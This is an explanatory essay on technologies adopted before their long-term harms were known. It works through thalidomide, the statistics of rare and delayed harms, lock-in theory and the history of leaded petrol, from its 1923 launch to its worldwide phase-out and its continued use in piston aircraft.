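# Technologies adopted before their long-term safety was known

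## What it means for use to run ahead of safety evidence

People often adopt a technology widely before anyone can know its long-term effects. Testing before release usually lasts months and covers hundreds or thousands of people, so it can miss harms that appear only after decades of use or among millions of users. A well-known example is thalidomide, a sedative that the German firm Chemie Grünenthal launched in November 1957 and advertised as completely harmless.

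Firms sold thalidomide in 46 countries (Vargesson, 2015, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*), and doctors soon prescribed it for morning sickness too. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, the neurologist R. Voss told Grünenthal in October 1959 about three patients with nerve damage after a year of use. The firm replied that it had not heard of such side effects, although its representatives had been hearing of cold hands, tingling and giddiness since April. By the end of May 1961 doctors had linked at least 1,300 cases of nerve damage to long-term use.

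In the same years, women who had taken the drug in early pregnancy gave birth to children with shortened or missing limbs. William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, and Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, each traced the defects to thalidomide in 1961. Lenz found that 41 of 46 mothers of such children had taken it, according to Sydney University Press. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in Germany that November. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. In October 1962 the US Congress passed a law requiring drug makers to prove that a drug works before selling it.

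*Uptake* means how many people or systems use a technology, and how fast that number grows. Thalidomide became one of the best-selling drugs in the world within about four years. *Validation* is evidence that a technology works safely under the conditions, and for the length of time, in which people use it. Grünenthal had very little of this evidence for thalidomide. The first clinical report, by a doctor named Jung in 1956, described 300 patients but had no placebo group and did not record how long they took the drug. Jung did follow the blood counts of 20 patients for four weeks. Those counts served as a *surrogate endpoint*, a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about, in this case freedom from lasting injury. *Latency* is the time between exposure to a technology and the appearance of the harm it causes. Thalidomide's nerve damage often appeared after a year or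 more of taking tablets, and the limb defects appeared at birth, months after exposure in early pregnancy.

*Dependence* means that stopping or replacing a technology is much harder or more expensive than never adopting it would have been. Physical dependence on a drug is one form. *Lock-in* is dependence that grows as people build equipment, skills and rules around a technology. Thalidomide created little of either because doctors could prescribe other sedatives. Grünenthal took it off the German market in the same month that Lenz sent the firm a written warning.

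The United States tightened its drug law after narrowly escaping the thalidomide disaster. Under the 1938 rules, a company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator, did not act within 60 days, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer reviewing thalidomide, refused the application because the safety data were too thin, and European reports of nerve damage had added to Kelsey's doubts. The American company had meanwhile given the drug to 1,200 doctors, and the FDA links 17 American births of deformed infants to it. US Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) instead requires the regulator's approval before anyone may sell a new drug. The act also requires makers to record and report experience with a drug after approval, an early legal basis for *post-market monitoring*,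 the systematic collection of evidence on a product after it has gone on sale.

The 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments are best known for requiring proof that a drug works, but thalidomide did work as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had opened the hearings behind the law in 1959 out of concern over drug prices and advertising, and the FDA later drafted the provisions meant to prevent another thalidomide. The effectiveness requirement still bears on safety indirectly. The law calls for "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and a control group that lets researchers see whether a drug works can also let them see whether it does harm. The strongest design of this kind is the *randomised trial*, which assigns people by chance to a treatment or a comparison so that researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the treatment.

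### Why tests before release miss harms

A test can miss a harm because the harm is rare, because it comes late, or because real use differs from the test.

Rarity is the easiest of these to put into numbers. Suppose that n people take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm. If each person runs the same risk p, independently of the others, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk still compatible with the result, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

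(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975, and a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley made it popular. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. No series reported a major blood vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. The upper limits still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, with the highest limits in the smallest series. By the same reasoning, four weeks of normal blood in Jung's 20 thalidomide patients was consistent with a true rate of abnormal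 blood of up to about 14%.

A trial of 3,000 people with no case of a given harm rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. If a harm affects 1 user in 10,000, a trial of that size has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) of showing even one case, and it would need about 30,000 people to raise that chance to 95%. If ten million people later take the drug, the harm will affect about 1,000 of them.

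Even when a case does turn up, the people who see it may not recognize it as harm from the technology. McBride's hospital handled 4,000 births a year, and he had never seen the thalidomide limb defect there before May 1961, so three cases in five weeks were enough to raise the alarm. A harm that looks like a common illness doesn't stand out in this way, and researchers can detect it only by comparing rates. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 would have a heart attack during a trial anyway, and the drug doubles that to 2 in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs roughly 23,500 people in each group.

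The rule of three gives a worst case, which people easily mistake for an estimate. Eypasch and colleagues point out that a small series has a high upper limit even if the operation is no more dangerous. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious upper limits can also backfire when used to make decisions. It recommends a Bayesian approach, which starts with a probability distribution over the possible risks (a prior) based on whatever earlier evidence exists, then updates it on the data. Supposedly neutral priors can't replace that evidence, because they give different answers. A prior that treats every value of p as equally likely gives an upper limit of about 3/n, while another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 1.9/n. For 3,000 people, these limits are about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,560. The case for an informative prior is sound where earlier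 evidence exists, for instance on chemical relatives of a new drug. For a truly new technology, there may be little to put into the prior, and the rule of three's limit is then about as much as anyone can honestly claim.

The rule also assumes that observations are independent, which is often untrue of engineered products. Every copy of a standardised design or shared component can have the same flaw, called a *common defect*. A thousand identical units that all ran well through one mild year provide much less information than a thousand independent trials, because whatever would make one fail would probably make the rest fail too.

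A larger trial still misses late harms if it ends too soon. ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline that European, Japanese and American regulators share, covers drugs for the long-term treatment of conditions that do not threaten life. Under it, trials are expected to include about 1,500 people in all, usually with 300 to 600 treated for six months and 100 for a year. By the rule of three, if none of those 100 people suffers a serious harm in a year, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which is the figure in the guideline. The ICH argues that short trials are justified because most adverse effects begin within the first few months, but it concedes that the information on timing is incomplete. It asks for larger or longer studies where animal tests or related drugs give cause for concern. Otherwise, regulators can approve a drug that people will take for decades when only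 100 people have taken it for a full year. Such trials follow no one long enough to detect a harm that takes five years to appear, so the rule of three sets no limit on its rate.

Thalidomide's safety tests were a poor match for how people used the drug. Grünenthal's researchers gave mice more than 5,000 mg per kilogram of body weight without killing them and took this as a sign of extremely low toxicity, but they did not measure how much of the drug reached the blood. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at the British distributor Distillers, suspected that the animals were not absorbing it. He was later proved right when a finely ground version in sugar solution, like the syrup Grünenthal had just begun selling for children, was highly toxic to mice. Nobody gave thalidomide to pregnant animals before it was sold to humans.

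Grünenthal maintains that it tested thalidomide to the standards of the time, and Vargesson treats it as an open question whether the company could have known the drug would harm embryos. *The History of Thalidomide* judges the testing superficial even by those standards and offers a strong comparison. In 1954 the researcher who introduced meprobamate, another sedative, fed it to rats for 15 months, mated them in the twelfth week and examined the young. A similar test of thalidomide might still have been misleading, because rat embryos damaged by the drug more often die in the womb than survive with deformities, and mice are less sensitive to it than rabbits or monkeys. But it would probably have shown smaller litters. Somers later gave thalidomide to pregnant rabbits and published the resulting limb deformities within five months of the drug's withdrawal.

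### How growth hides a late harm

Once a product is on sale, its users soon far outnumber the participants in any trial. Even when millions of people have used it without reported harm, the strength of that evidence for its safety depends on how long they have used it.

Let N(t) be the number of people who have ever used a technology by time t, and let it grow at a steady rate g, so that N(t) = N₀eᵍᵗ. The people with at least L years since first use are exactly those who had already started L years ago, and there are N(t − L) of them. Their share of all users is

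N(t − L) / N(t) = e^(−gL)

If the number of users doubles every year, the growth rate g is ln 2, or about 0.69. For a harm with a latency of five years, the share of users who have used the technology for at least that long is 2⁻⁵, or about 3%. The other 97% have not used it long enough to show the harm, however many users there are.

| Number of users doubles every | At least 5 years since first use | At least 10 years | At least 20 years |
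|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 2 years | 18% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 5 years | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 10 years | 71% | 50% | 25% |

Suppose a product has a million users, a number that has doubled every year, and no reported case of a harm that takes five years to develop. Only about 31,000 people have used it for five years, so the rule of three gives an upper limit on the risk of 3 in 31,000, or about 1 in 10,000. Applying the rule to all million users would wrongly give 3 in a million.

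Growth also makes harms that people have already noticed look rarer than they are. Suppose the number of users doubles every year and 1 user in 100 will fall ill exactly five years after first use. Only 1/32 of users started early enough to have fallen ill, so the visible rate is 1 in 3,200. If the first exposure is enough to cause the illness, 31 more cases are already on their way for each one that doctors have seen, and a ban would not stop them. The epidemic of limb defects ended within months of thalidomide's withdrawal, which settled the argument against the drug's defenders, but that proof came quickly only because the latency was short. With a five-year latency, cases would have kept climbing for five years after the ban, and a sceptic could have cited them as evidence that the drug was not the cause.

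The formula assumes that growth has been steady for at least L years. It counts time since first use, so it overstates real exposure wherever people try a product and give it up. It also leaves out the time people take to recognise a harm after it appears. For thalidomide, that delay mattered more than latency. The first affected child was born in December 1956, to the wife of a Grünenthal employee who had brought home samples, and the drug was not withdrawn until nearly five years later. When users double every year, each extra year of delay doubles the number exposed. When growth slows, the share of long-term users rises, and the evidence improves just as uptake is complete.

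### Why control comes late

By the time a technology's harms are known, stopping its use may be hard. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, Collingridge wrote, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Once wide use has revealed the effects, the technology is so entrenched that control is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem and preferred to keep technologies easy to alter, so that people could correct mistakes when they found them.

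The dilemma between controlling a technology early and knowing its long-term effects is not absolute. Thalidomide was widely used, yet it left the German market within weeks of Lenz's warning because so little depended on it. Late control is hard when people depend on a technology, and dependence tends to grow with uptake but does not have to. The information problem also eases when some countries adopt later than others. Kelsey could draw on European experience when she reviewed thalidomide, so the United States had some knowledge of the drug's effects while it could still control the drug early. That knowledge came from harm to people in the 46 countries where thalidomide was already on sale.

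Economists have worked out in more detail how dependence grows. In 1985, Paul David argued that the QWERTY typewriter keyboard had remained standard even though better layouts existed. He named three conditions for such an outcome: parts of the system have to fit each other, as typists' skills have to fit their machines; a standard becomes cheaper as more people share it; and investments in equipment and training are hard to reverse. According to *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, irreversible investment makes switching costly, while the need for parts to fit together and the savings from a shared standard make gradual change impractical and sudden change expensive to coordinate.

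W. Brian Arthur reached a similar result in 1989 with a model of two competing technologies, A and B. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer A by an amount d and half prefer B by the same amount, but each sale of a technology adds r to its value for later buyers, for example because parts become cheaper or more people know how to use it. Once A's lead in sales exceeds d/r, even buyers who prefer B choose A, so A makes every later sale. With d = 100 and r = 1, a lead of 101 sales is enough, and chance will eventually give one technology that lead.

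Suppose A turns out to harm each user by an amount h. A newcomer who prefers B and considers only their own gains and losses will still choose A as long as r times the lead is greater than d + h. At a lead of 1,000 sales, that buyer will accept any harm below 900. The harm that buyers tolerate rises with A's lead, even though nobody has become more careless.

Existing users make a similar calculation when deciding whether to replace a technology. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* gives the condition that the discounted value of the gain from the new technology must exceed the cost of switching. Otherwise each user does best to stay put, even where everyone would be better off if all of them moved. If a technology does damage worth h a year, and people discount the future at 5% a year, ending the damage for good is worth h/0.05, or 20 years of damage, so replacement is worthwhile only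 if it costs less than that. If the damage falls on someone other than the person paying for the replacement, the payer does better to keep the old technology even at a much lower replacement cost.

Liebowitz and Margolis dispute that any of this has done much harm in practice. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) found the QWERTY story in major newspapers and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards, and concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. If they are right, QWERTY is not a case of lock-in to an inferior technology, although it is the most famous example given. David and Arthur's mechanism would still hold, because switching costs exist however good a keyboard is, but the claim that markets often get stuck with bad standards would need other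 evidence.

Their more general objection, as Langlois (2009) explains in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, is that they take seriously only what they call third-degree path dependence, where the outcome is regrettable afterwards and someone could have remedied it beforehand. If people chose sensibly given what they knew and learned better later, the result is unfortunate but not a market failure. Applied to safety, this is a demanding standard, and a fair one for deciding whether anyone was at fault. It is less comforting to the people harmed, and it sets aside the possibility that a slower rollout, or a design that is easier to reverse, would have been worthwhile because nobody knew the long-term risks. Much therefore depends on what people could have found out at the time and how much effort and money that would have taken, which only the historical record can settle. The eight cases that follow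 are leaded petrol, heart-rhythm drugs, opioids for chronic pain, lightweight concrete, France's standardised reactors, open-source code, mobile phones and artificial intelligence.

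## Leaded petrol, 1923 to the present

Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States on 1 February 1923, despite warnings from government scientists, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. It is ordinary petrol with about one part in a thousand of tetraethyl lead, an oily liquid. Drivers burned it for half a century before researchers showed that low doses of lead harm children, and by then many engines ran poorly without it.

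### Why engines came to need lead

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air, then lights it with a spark. The flame should spread smoothly across the cylinder. If the engine compresses the mixture too much, the last of it gets so hot that it explodes before the flame arrives, and the shock rattles the metal. This is called engine knock, and it wastes power and can wreck the engine.

Designers could not simply squeeze less, because much of an engine's efficiency comes from compression. In the ideal engine of the textbooks, the share of the fuel's heat that becomes work is

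efficiency = 1 − r^(−0.4)

where r, the compression ratio, is the cylinder's largest volume divided by its smallest. A ratio of 4, about normal for cars of the early 1920s, gives 43%. A ratio of 7 gives 54%, or about a quarter more work from the same fuel. Real engines fall well short of both figures, but they gain from compression in much the same way.

At General Motors (GM), the research chief Charles Kettering and the engineer Thomas Midgley spent years looking for an additive that would stop knock, the early explosion of fuel in the cylinder. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (Kovarik, 1994) draws on company files that became public only in 1991. On 9 December 1921, a trace of tetraethyl lead stopped the knock in the laboratory's test engine, and two or three grams per gallon were enough. The compound breaks down in the hot cylinder into fine particles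 of lead oxide, which interrupt the chain reactions that cause knock. The same particles caked the spark plugs and burned the valves, so the engineers added bromine compounds, which turned the lead into salts that left with the exhaust and ended up in the street.

The additive did little in existing cars except stop the knocking noise, as Midgley told people who wrote in hoping to double their mileage. Saving fuel required new engines with higher compression, which knocked on ordinary petrol. Once manufacturers designed engines around leaded fuel, their customers had to keep buying it. This was the kind of lock-in Paul David described, because the fuel and engine had to be compatible. By the late 1930s, nearly 90% of American petrol contained lead.

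### Deaths in the plants

In October 1922, before the first sale, William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the US Public Health Service, warned of "a serious menace to the public health" and predicted that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. The historians Rosner and Markowitz found the warning in the service's files (*A 'Gift of God'?*, 1985). A senior colleague proposed experiments, but the director of the laboratory division objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. When the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the chemical company DuPont about the danger, Midgley, who spent that winter recovering from lead poisoning, answered for the firms. He admitted that nobody had gathered experimental data, but expected the average street to have too little lead to detect.

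GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to expose animals to the exhaust. Under the first contract, in September 1923, the Bureau agreed to give the press no progress reports. By August 1924 its scientists needed the company's approval to publish. Bureau officials kept the word "lead" out of their letters in case a newspaper got hold of one.

Factory workers were the first to die. Concentrated tetraethyl lead passes through the skin and lungs and attacks the brain. Workers at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, called the plant the House of the Butterflies because poisoned men would stop mid-conversation and snatch at imaginary insects. In late October 1924, five of the 49 men in Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead unit at Bayway, also in New Jersey, died within days, and 35 more fell seriously ill. DuPont engineers had visited the month before and seen men open the reaction vessel by hand and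 shovel out the steaming residue, but Standard Oil dismissed their warnings. Kovarik counts eight further deaths at Deepwater and two at GM's works in Dayton, Ohio.

The day after the fifth Bayway man died, the Bureau of Mines announced that its test animals were unharmed. Cecil Drinker, a professor of public health at Harvard, called the study inadequate, and other critics pointed out that the Bureau had ventilated the cages well and let no lead dust build up. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol.

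The deaths put leaded petrol on the front pages, but they drew attention to the less important hazard, the concentrated liquid. Drivers and pedestrians would breathe small amounts of lead salts from exhaust every day, and lead accumulates in the body. A company could make a factory safer with closed pipework and ventilation, but Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, asked how anyone was going to control conditions across the whole country.

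### The conference of May 1925

The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, suspended sales on 5 May 1925. By then drivers had bought about 300 million gallons of leaded petrol. On 20 May Cumming brought the companies, public health experts and trade unions together in Washington. He told them at the start that no federal law gave his service any power over the fuel, even if it proved harmful.

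Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum, at a time when geologists thought the country might have only 20 or 30 years of oil left. The leading critic was Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, whose argument in the Public Health Service's proceedings of the conference (1925) still holds. Many house painters and typesetters already carried nearly as much lead as their bodies could tolerate, so a small extra dose from the street could make large numbers of them ill, even if it did nothing to a person with no other exposure. Henderson also observed that the government would have had full authority over petrol if it had been a food. He asked for a law to close the gap, but Congress did not pass one.

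The conference asked Cumming to appoint seven experts, pay for their work entirely from public money, and report by 1 January 1926 if possible.

### The committee's study

The seven were not sympathetic to the industry. David Edsall, dean of Harvard Medical School, had criticised the Bureau of Mines report, and the pharmacologist Reid Hunt had sent Midgley an alarmed letter in 1922. But the group had only about seven months and could have followed new users of the fuel for only a few of them, so it looked for men who had already used it. It found them in Dayton and Cincinnati, where leaded petrol had been on sale longest and some customers still had stocks.

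The US Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) describes a method that was careful for its time. One doctor took each man's work history, gave him a random number and removed any badge that might reveal his employer. Three other doctors examined him without knowing his group. Laboratory staff, working from numbered samples, measured the lead in his faeces and looked for stippling, a speckling of the red blood cells that lead causes. The study also included men from two factories with known lead poisoning, to check that the tests could detect lead.

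| Men examined | Number | Showing stippled red cells |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary petrol | 36 | 12% |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | 12% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, ordinary petrol | 21 | 24% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded petrol | 57 | 46% |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | over 90% |

The drivers' results were the same whichever fuel they used. Garage workers who handled leaded petrol had more stippled red blood cells and more lead in their faeces than those who did not, and the committee thought the fuel was probably responsible for the extra lead. None of them had recognisable lead poisoning. In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline", provided that states regulated it and the mixture stayed below about one part in 1,300.

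The committee examined too few men to settle even whether leaded fuel increased stippling, the effect it could see. Stippling was nearly twice as common among garage workers who worked with leaded fuel, but the comparison group had only 21 men, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve. None of the 134 men who had used or handled the fuel, for a median of about two years, was clearly poisoned. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true poisoning rate of up to about 2%.

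The men also poorly represented the people who would later breathe the exhaust, because they were all adults and lead does most damage to young children. Leaded petrol had never made up more than 5% of sales in either city, so the study could show how it affected individual drivers but not how it would affect a city where nearly every car used it. At three grams of lead per gallon, all the leaded petrol sold by May 1925 contained at most about 900 tonnes of lead. By the early 1970s, American drivers were burning about 300 times that much lead every year.

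The committee acknowledged that its findings came from a small number of people over a comparatively brief period, that conditions might change if the fuel became widespread, and that even slight storage of lead might eventually cause "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged Cumming to ask Congress for the money to continue it.

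Sales of leaded petrol resumed in June 1926, and newspapers and the trade treated the committee's report as showing that it was safe. The Public Health Service declined to fund any more work. It agreed with Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical consultant, that the industry should pay for further studies, under the service's supervision, because the committee had found no immediate danger. Kehoe carried out the studies and in 1928 reported no evidence of a hazard. The lead industry built and equipped his laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university. Years later Kehoe wrote that the laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead.

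### Kehoe's rule

Kehoe had stated the principle behind this arrangement at the 1925 conference. He promised that if anyone could show an actual danger to the public, the distribution of leaded petrol "will be discontinued from that moment". Until then, he argued, nobody should give up so useful a product because of opinion. The historian Alan Loeb later named this the Kehoe rule. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) treats it as the policy that governed lead in the American environment for about four decades.

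Kehoe's position was reasonable in 1925. Leaded petrol saved fuel, and many engineers expected a shortage. Drivers had used it for 27 months without one confirmed case of poisoning among the public, and all the deaths had come from making or mixing the concentrate. The critics had general knowledge of lead but almost no measurements of exhaust. They proposed withholding the fuel until someone had conclusively shown it to be harmless, which no experiment can do. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also quietly working for Ethyl, wrote privately that the same reasoning would rule out petrol itself. Most of the public health experts at the conference agreed with Kehoe on this point.

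A rule that waits for proof of harm works only if somebody is looking for that proof, and after 1926 the only people looking were paid by firms that stood to lose if they found it. The rule also did not specify what would count as proof or who would judge it. Kehoe defined lead poisoning by its clinical symptoms and put the danger level for small children at about 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL), which excluded any harm too slight for a doctor to recognise. Meanwhile, the number of engines that needed lead kept growing, so the promise to stop at once became harder to keep every year, as Collingridge's dilemma would predict. Henderson had foreseen this in 1925, when he said that lead poisoning would develop so insidiously that the fuel would be in nearly universal use "before the public and the government awaken to the situation".

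The committee had proposed a workable middle course between Kehoe and his critics, which was to allow the fuel and use public money to keep monitoring its users. Ethyl would have lost nothing by this if the fuel was safe. Researchers in the 1930s might have missed the harm, since small amounts of lead were difficult to measure, but they could have compared exposed towns with unexposed ones, which no longer existed by the time independent scientists took up the question.

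### Whether there were alternatives

Kehoe's argument was stronger if lead had no substitute. Midgley told the American Chemical Society in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only material available, but his own work contradicted this. In 1920 he had applied for a patent on a blend of alcohol and petrol, and in October 1921 he drove a car with a compression ratio of 7 from Dayton to Indianapolis on petrol containing 30% alcohol. Later he advised Navy fliers planning to cross the Pacific to avoid leaded fuel, because it still fouled engines, and to use a mixture of petrol, alcohol and benzol, a coal product that is mostly benzene.

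Alternatives existed, but it is less clear whether they could have replaced lead everywhere at a similar price. GM's contracts treated three grams of the lead fluid per gallon as equal to 40% benzene. Thomas Boyd, a chemist in Midgley's laboratory, estimated that all the coal mined in America in 1920 could supply enough benzene to replace a fifth of the country's petrol. At 40% per gallon, that would have treated only half the supply. Benzene also causes leukaemia, so using it widely might have done great harm over many years too.

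Alcohol supplies had more room to grow. DuPont calculated in 1919 that replacing all petrol with alcohol would take 50 to 60% of the nation's grain and sugar crops, and GM's researchers repeated such figures as an objection. But stopping knock required only a blend, and by the same calculation a 20% blend would have taken 10 to 12% of those crops. That was still a large and expensive demand, and Prohibition, the national ban on alcoholic drinks, made it harder to meet. Kettering was excited for a while by iron carbonyl, a German additive that its makers called practically non-poisonous and that looked cheaper than lead. When he tried it in a Buick, it caked the spark plugs, and Ethyl's engineers said it wore out the cylinders. Its makers disputed the wear and sold it in Germany from 1926.

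Better refining was probably the best alternative to lead. Improved refining raised the knock resistance of petrol by 20 to 30 points on the scale later known as octane, while the usual dose of lead added about nine. In a 1960 interview Boyd said that refining had done more than lead to improve the engine, and Howard, who had called lead a gift of God, agreed. Without lead, American cars might have gained compression more slowly and petrol might have cost a little more. But Ethyl had a strong financial reason to prefer lead. Midgley expected gross revenue of three cents on every treated gallon, and Kovarik puts the cost of making and distributing the additive at under one cent.

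### How researchers established the harm

The first serious challenge to Kehoe came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. Patterson had used lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth, which required learning how to keep stray lead out of his samples. In 1965 he published estimates of how much lead people would carry if industry had never released any. He calculated that the typical American carried about 100 times that amount. Natural air contained about 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, while the air of American cities contained more than 1 microgram, some 2,000 times as much.

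Kehoe had argued that lead was a natural part of the body and that people excreted as much as they took in, so the amounts he found in ordinary people were normal and therefore safe. Patterson showed that these ordinary people were heavily contaminated. The mistake goes back to the 1926 study, which compared the drivers with staff from the Washington laboratory that conducted it, found similar traces of lead in both, and called the staff's samples normal. Patterson told a Senate hearing in 1966 that public health agencies had been wrong to work with the lead industry in judging the danger. His measurements proved that nearly everyone was exposed to lead, but could not prove that the exposure harmed them.

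In the early 1970s many health officials still doubted that petrol was a major source of lead poisoning. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, an account of the first federal rule, describes their reasoning. Children were arriving in hospital with blood lead levels of 60 to 80 µg/dL and flakes of old paint visible on their X-rays. Officials thought a campaign against leaded petrol would probably draw money and attention away from peeling paint.

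Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician, looked for damage in children who had no symptoms. Blood was a poor guide to past exposure, since lead stays in it for only about five weeks before much of it moves into bone. Needleman collected milk teeth shed by schoolchildren in two Massachusetts towns, because teeth store lead over years. He compared 58 children with high lead in their teeth with 100 who had little. The high-lead group scored about four points lower on IQ tests, and teachers who did not know the lead results rated children with more lead in their teeth as more distractible and disorganised. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, the study, published in 1979, was the first convincing evidence of IQ loss at relatively low exposure.

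A doctor could not detect a loss of four IQ points in a single child, but across a population it is a serious injury. If the average falls from 100 to 96 and the spread stays the same, the share of children scoring below 70 rises from 2.3% to 4.2%. Researchers could have tested for this loss in 1926, because IQ tests already existed and about 220 children in each of two groups give an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference. The hard part would have been measuring the children's exposure to lead and finding a comparison group that differed in nothing else.

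The main objection to Needleman's result was that children with more lead often come from poorer homes, and poverty itself lowers test scores. Needleman adjusted for family background, but such adjustments are never perfect. Later studies that followed children from early life made the objection much weaker. A pooled analysis of seven such groups, with 1,333 children, found lower IQ even in those whose blood lead had never exceeded 7.5 µg/dL. Each additional unit of lead also does the most harm at the lowest levels. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* cites a study that estimated a loss of 7.4 IQ points as blood lead rises from 0 to 10 µg/dL, and only 2.5 more between 10 and 30. Kehoe, by contrast, had assumed a threshold below which lead does no harm.

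Removing lead from petrol then gave the clearest evidence of where the lead in people's blood had come from. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a US survey of 1976 to 1980 nearly 80% of young children had more than 10 µg/dL, and almost all had more than 5. Over those four years average blood lead in the survey fell by 37%, in step with the amount of lead sold in petrol. Paint could not explain a drop that fast. In Shanghai, which began its phase-out in 1997, the share of children above 10 µg/dL fell from 57.8% in 1997 to 25.7% in 1998 and 5.8% by 2006, according to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*. Other sources of lead may have declined over the longer period, but a fall of more than half in one year closely fits the change of fuel.

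The best-known estimate of the total damage in the United States comes from Michael McFarland and colleagues in 2022. Ritter (2026), in *Childhood Lead-Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At-Risk Housing Nationwide*, gives their figure as roughly 824 million IQ points lost among Americans alive in 2015, or about 2.6 points each. McFarland's team took childhood blood lead levels from national surveys, used past sales of leaded petrol to estimate levels for people who grew up before the surveys began, and converted blood lead into IQ using earlier studies. People born between 1951 and 1980 bear most of the loss.

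The estimate of 824 million lost IQ points comes from a model and is uncertain. No national blood survey covered the children of the 1950s and 1960s, when much of the exposure took place, so their lead levels are inferred. The conversion from blood lead to IQ relies on observational studies and is sensitive to how steeply IQ falls at low doses. Blood tests also cannot show whether lead came from petrol, paint or pipes, so the total includes some loss that petrol did not cause. The loss would still be enormous if the true total were several times smaller.

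### Leaving lead behind

The United States began phasing out leaded petrol in 1973, before Needleman's study. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required larger filling stations to offer unleaded petrol and issued a second rule that reduced the lead in other petrol in stages. Ethyl sued over the reductions. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld them, ruling that the agency could act on a significant risk without proving that anyone had already been injured. That decision reversed Kehoe's rule in American law. Sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles ended in 1996.

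The catalytic converter did as much as the health evidence to drive the move to unleaded petrol. It removes carbon monoxide and other pollutants from exhaust, and carmakers began fitting it widely in 1975 models to meet new limits on smog. Lead coats the catalyst and disables it, and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) says one tankful of leaded petrol can be enough. The need for compatibility, which had once kept drivers on leaded fuel, now required owners of new cars to use unleaded, and the market for lead shrank as old cars were scrapped.

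Poorer countries phased out leaded petrol much later. In 2002 drivers in 117 countries, including all of Africa, could still buy it. That year UNEP helped to set up a partnership of governments, campaigners and oil companies to end its use. The partnership worked to refute the belief that unleaded fuel would ruin engines, and it gave refineries practical help. Sub-Saharan Africa had stopped using leaded petrol by 2006, but the worldwide phase-out took another 15 years. Innospec, the last maker of tetraethyl lead, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. Algeria's state oil company stopped producing leaded petrol in 2020 and spent ten months cleaning its tanks and pipes. In July 2021 the government confirmed that no filling station sold it.

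The quick switch in Africa suggests that the direct cost of stopping was modest once refiners set out to do it. Removing the lead already released is harder. Vehicles emitted more than nine million tonnes of it, and much of that remains in the topsoil. Chen and colleagues report that old petrol lead, stirred up as dust, still accounts for 30 to 40% of the lead in London's air.

### Piston aircraft

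Small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded fuel. The standard grade in the United States is 100LL, where LL stands for "low lead". Many of these engines have high compression and run near full power during take-off and climb, when knock can destroy an engine within minutes. They therefore need fuel with a very high octane rating, and a few grams of lead per gallon provide it more easily than anything else. To reach that rating without lead, refiners have to blend in large amounts of other high-octane ingredients, much as Midgley did with alcohol, and these can affect seals, tanks and paint.

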